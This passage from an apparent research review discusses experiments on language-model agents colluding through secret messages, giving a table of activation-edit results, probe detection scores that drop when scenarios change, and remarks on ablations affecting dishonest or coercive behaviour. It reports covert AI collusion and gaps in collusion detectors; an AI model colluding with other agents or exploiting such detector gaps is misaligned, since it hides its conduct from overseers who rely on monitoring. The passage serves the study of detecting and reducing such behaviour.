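| Edit to the receiver | Negative hands read as hot |
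|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Exact swap | 30% |
| Stronger swap | 57% |
| Random pairs of words, stronger swap | At most 2% |

The random pairs show that the effect was specific to these directions. However, the edit didn't behave like a true exchange, which would have made the receiver read hot hands as negative. Under the exact swap, the receiver still read 90% of them as hot, compared with 81% without any edit. The edit seems to have pushed the receiver towards "hot" whatever the message was.

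More importantly, the edit changed how the receiver interpreted the secret message but didn't stop it from colluding, much like replacing one planned rhyme with another. Molinari and Bettineschi didn't test whether ablating the words for concealment or misrepresentation would reduce collusion, or whether the edited agent could still cooperate honestly.

Their comparison of detectors is relevant to whether training could target collusion. If circuit breakers work mainly by recognising harmful activations, collusion has to be recognisable in situations that the training didn't cover. The researchers measured how often each detector scored a random collusion run above a random honest one, so guessing would give 0.5. Probes trained on labelled examples averaged 0.993 on new subjects in the same kind of scenario, but 0.729 when the scenarios also gave the agents different roles. A training method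 that depended on similar signals might work well on familiar forms of collusion and miss many others.

None of these experiments measured both how much an edit reduced scheming or manipulation and how much it impaired honest planning. *Persona Vectors* comes closest, because it reports a general capability score alongside the target effect. The two Anthropic ablations that changed dishonest or coercive behaviour removed restraints and made the behaviour worse. None of the experiments tested whether removing the aim behind such behaviour would leave planning intact.
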